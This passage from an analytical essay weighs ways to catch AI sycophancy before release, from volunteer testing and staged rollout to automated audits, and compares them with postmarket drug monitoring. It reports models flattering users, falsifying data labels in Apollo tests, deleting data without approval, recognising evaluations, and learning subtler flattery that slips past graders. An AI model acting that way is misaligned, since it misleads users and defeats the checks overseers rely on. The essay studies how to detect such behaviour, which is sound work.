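It is most uncertain whether volunteers would object to flattery. The vocal users who ridiculed HH and the reviewers who criticised Astra show that keen users can be severe. But voters on Chatbot Arena often preferred agreement even when the user was wrong about a personal matter. No one has compared how volunteers and other users judge the same flattering model, so volunteers might be stricter or more lenient than a random sample.

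The best argument for an alpha phase is that volunteers can describe what went wrong. A volunteer can write "it took my side before I'd finished explaining" and attach the conversation, whereas a thumbs-down from someone in an A/B test could have almost any cause. Volunteers who signed up to give feedback are also more likely to write than people who never asked to test anything. However, OpenAI's *Early access terms* do not require users to provide feedback. If the alpha phase worked the same way, OpenAI would hear only from testers who felt strongly enough to write.

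An invented example shows how much the number of reports could depend on what OpenAI tells and asks its testers. Suppose that 60 percent of 1,000 volunteers encounter flattery on a subject they care about, half of those recognise it, and half of those object. If one in five of the remaining 150 people writes to OpenAI, it receives 30 reports. Telling testers about flattery in advance might raise recognition from 50 to 80 percent, which would produce 48 reports. If OpenAI instead asked every tester a direct question at the end and four in five answered, it would receive 120.

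An alpha phase doesn't by itself make the developer act on complaints. OpenAI overruled its own staff's doubts about HH, so it would have to decide beforehand how many complaints from volunteers, or how serious a complaint, would delay a release.

### Choosing testers differently

The alternatives help with different conditions, and none of them ensures that the developer acts.

| | Encounter | Recognise | Object | Report |
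|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random invitations or quotas | More kinds of user | No change | Better if volunteers are unusually lenient | Probably fewer comments |
| Telling testers what to look for | Better if they get tasks to try | Much better | Little change | Better |
| Asking about outcomes weeks later | Better for slow effects | Less necessary | Less necessary | Better |
| Evaluations and audits | Depends on the test conversations | Depends on the grader | Unnecessary | Automatic |
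| Staged release with monitoring | Best, if enough people have access | Depends on the grader | Unnecessary | Automatic |

Inviting random users may not eliminate self-selection, because most of them might decline. If 5 percent accept, the company has another group of volunteers, though probably less eager ones. It can avoid this by assigning people to the new model without asking, as in an A/B test, but OpenAI tested HH that way and users preferred it.

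Quotas would be more useful if they covered preference for flattery. A company could show each applicant a flattering and a candid response about the same quarrel and record which one the applicant prefers. Suppose 70 percent of applicants choose the flattering response, compared with 55 percent of a random sample of users. The company could then multiply the ratings of testers who prefer flattery by 0.79 (55 ÷ 70) and those of the others by 1.5 (45 ÷ 30), so that each group's weight matches its share of users. This would correct the average rating but would not make testers who prefer flattery any better at noticing it.

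Paying evaluators is another way to avoid relying on enthusiasts. After users protested about losing GPT-4o, Surge AI had 490 paid evaluators compare it with GPT-5 in 850 conversations, without knowing which model was which. They spent 750 hours, or about 53 minutes per conversation, which is far more attention than a Chatbot Arena vote usually gets. But each evaluator spent only about an hour and a half in total, and people paid to talk to a model about a quarrel may not be involved in a real one.

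### Telling testers what to look for

A company can cheaply help its volunteers recognize flattery by giving them a page of instructions. The instructions could ask Marek, the baker, to show the model the letter he wrote to his business partner twice, once as the sender and once as the recipient. If the model sides with whichever person he claims to be, he can recognize the flattery without having to judge whether its praise was fair.

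Instructions can also direct testers' attention away from flattery and manipulation. Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Feature Tester* describes a university group that tries new ChatGPT features before the rest of the campus and helps the IT department find out whether the features are usable and the documentation is clear. A member who noticed flattery might reasonably think that reporting it was outside the group's job.

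Experts with a specific task can find faults that a casual user would miss. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days of access to a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A volunteer who received those labels would probably have had no reason to check them. However, Apollo was testing for sabotage, and no comparable result exists for volunteers told by a company to look for flattery before a release.

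The main weakness of instructions is that testers concentrate on the problems listed. They may also overreport those problems, since volunteers tend to oblige, and some would start to see flattery in ordinary politeness. A company could correct for overreporting by giving half of the testers the old model with the same instructions. If 20 percent of testers complain of flattery with the new model and 18 percent with the old one, the new model is probably not much more flattering.

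### Asking about outcomes weeks later

A company could also ask testers about their lives instead of the model. Four weeks after Marek's first conversation about his letter, the company could ask whether he sent it, whether he regrets it and how he is getting on with his partner. He could answer these questions without having recognised any flattery. The three-week trial of a sycophantic AI used similar questions to detect the drop in satisfaction with real social interactions.

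That was an academic experiment. No AI company appears to have published a similar survey of its own early testers.

People quarrel and make up for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, so the answers mean little without a comparison group. Time is a greater difficulty. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 24 June 2026 and replaced it on 6 August, 43 days later. A four-week trial of the June version, with another survey two weeks after it ended, would have finished one day before the replacement. The results could still have helped OpenAI with the next model if the two models were similar enough.

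### Evaluations and automated audits

An evaluation that scores sycophancy directly can detect it even if no tester objects to it. The GPT-5 results are the clearest example. Automated audits go further by having one AI model play the user through a long conversation while another grades the responses. According to a fact-checking note, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 in audits with Petri, which works this way.

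These scores depend on how well the grader detects sycophancy. With GPT-5, OpenAI also used its sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to avoid the flattery the grader could detect. *GPT-5s are alive* accepts that subtler flattery would be a large improvement in the short term, but warns that training against flattery may eventually teach models to flatter people without their realising.

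For example, suppose a grader catches 90 percent of blatant flattery and 10 percent of subtle flattery. An old model produces 10 blatant and 5 subtle cases in every 100 responses, and the grader flags 9.5 of them on average. After training, the model produces 1 blatant case and 12 subtle ones, and the grader flags 2.1. The measured rate has fallen by 78 percent, but the true rate has fallen by only about 13 percent, from 15 cases per 100 responses to 13.

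The autumn 2025 audit of ChatGPT used its own conversations and graders and also found GPT-5 about half as sycophantic as GPT-4o, which is some evidence that the improvement was real. A developer can check whether an improvement extends beyond the graders used in training by keeping one grader out of training and using it only to test the finished model.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at one setting and 51 percent at a higher one. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

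One remedy is to test models on real conversations. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to its models, left each conversation unchanged up to the final turn, and had the new model complete that turn. Another model simulated the software tools. Astra took actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of tasks, so the simulation was still detectable, but far less obvious than Apollo's tests.

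A company could do the same with conversations about quarrels and business plans, subject to users' privacy. It would learn how the new model responds to messages from thousands of real people without exposing them to it. But the method produces only the model's next response, so it can't show whether a user would have confided more after being flattered, or what the model would have done ten responses later.

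### Staged release and the comparison with drugs

In a staged release, the company gives a model to a small share of users and extends access only if nothing goes wrong. This tests the model in normal use, and automated monitoring can find flattery even when users enjoy it. Anthropic has shown that such monitoring is feasible. Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes its May 2026 finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality, so an overall average could hide a serious problem with one topic.

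Anthropic was studying a model that people were already using. To decide whether to extend a release, a company would need the same figures for the old and new models, and a limit it had set in advance. The main weakness is that some users receive the flattery before anyone measures it.

Drug regulators accept a similar risk. Companies test a drug on selected patients, usually against a comparison group, and regulators continue to watch for harm after approval. Downing et al. (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32 percent) were later withdrawn, given a new boxed warning (the agency's most prominent kind) or named in a public safety communication. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

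Most of the events were warnings, and the agency withdrew only three of the drugs for safety reasons, so the 32 percent is not the share it should have rejected. But these drugs had been tested much more rigorously than a few weeks with volunteers would allow, and new risks still emerged years later. Events were also about 1.9 times as frequent for drugs approved close to the agency's deadline. This is only a correlation, but it is a concern for an industry that often makes changes in the last days before a launch.

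In some respects, AI companies are better placed than drug regulators. They can analyse conversations as they happen, whereas regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report side effects. OpenAI also replaced HH for everyone within days, and no drug company could do that with pills people already have at home.

In other respects the comparison is too favorable to AI companies. A drug maker must show an outside regulator that its product is safe enough to sell, and must report serious side effects afterwards. OpenAI decided for itself whether to release HH. Patients also usually dislike side effects and mention them to a doctor, who may have seen the same complaint before. Someone growing dependent on a chatbot may not mind it, and may have nobody responsible for asking about it.

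A drug also stays chemically the same for decades, so a warning in its fifth year still helps the people taking it. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for about 21 months and changed several times in that period. If its harms had taken as long to emerge as those of the median drug in the study, OpenAI would have learned of them more than two years after retiring the model.
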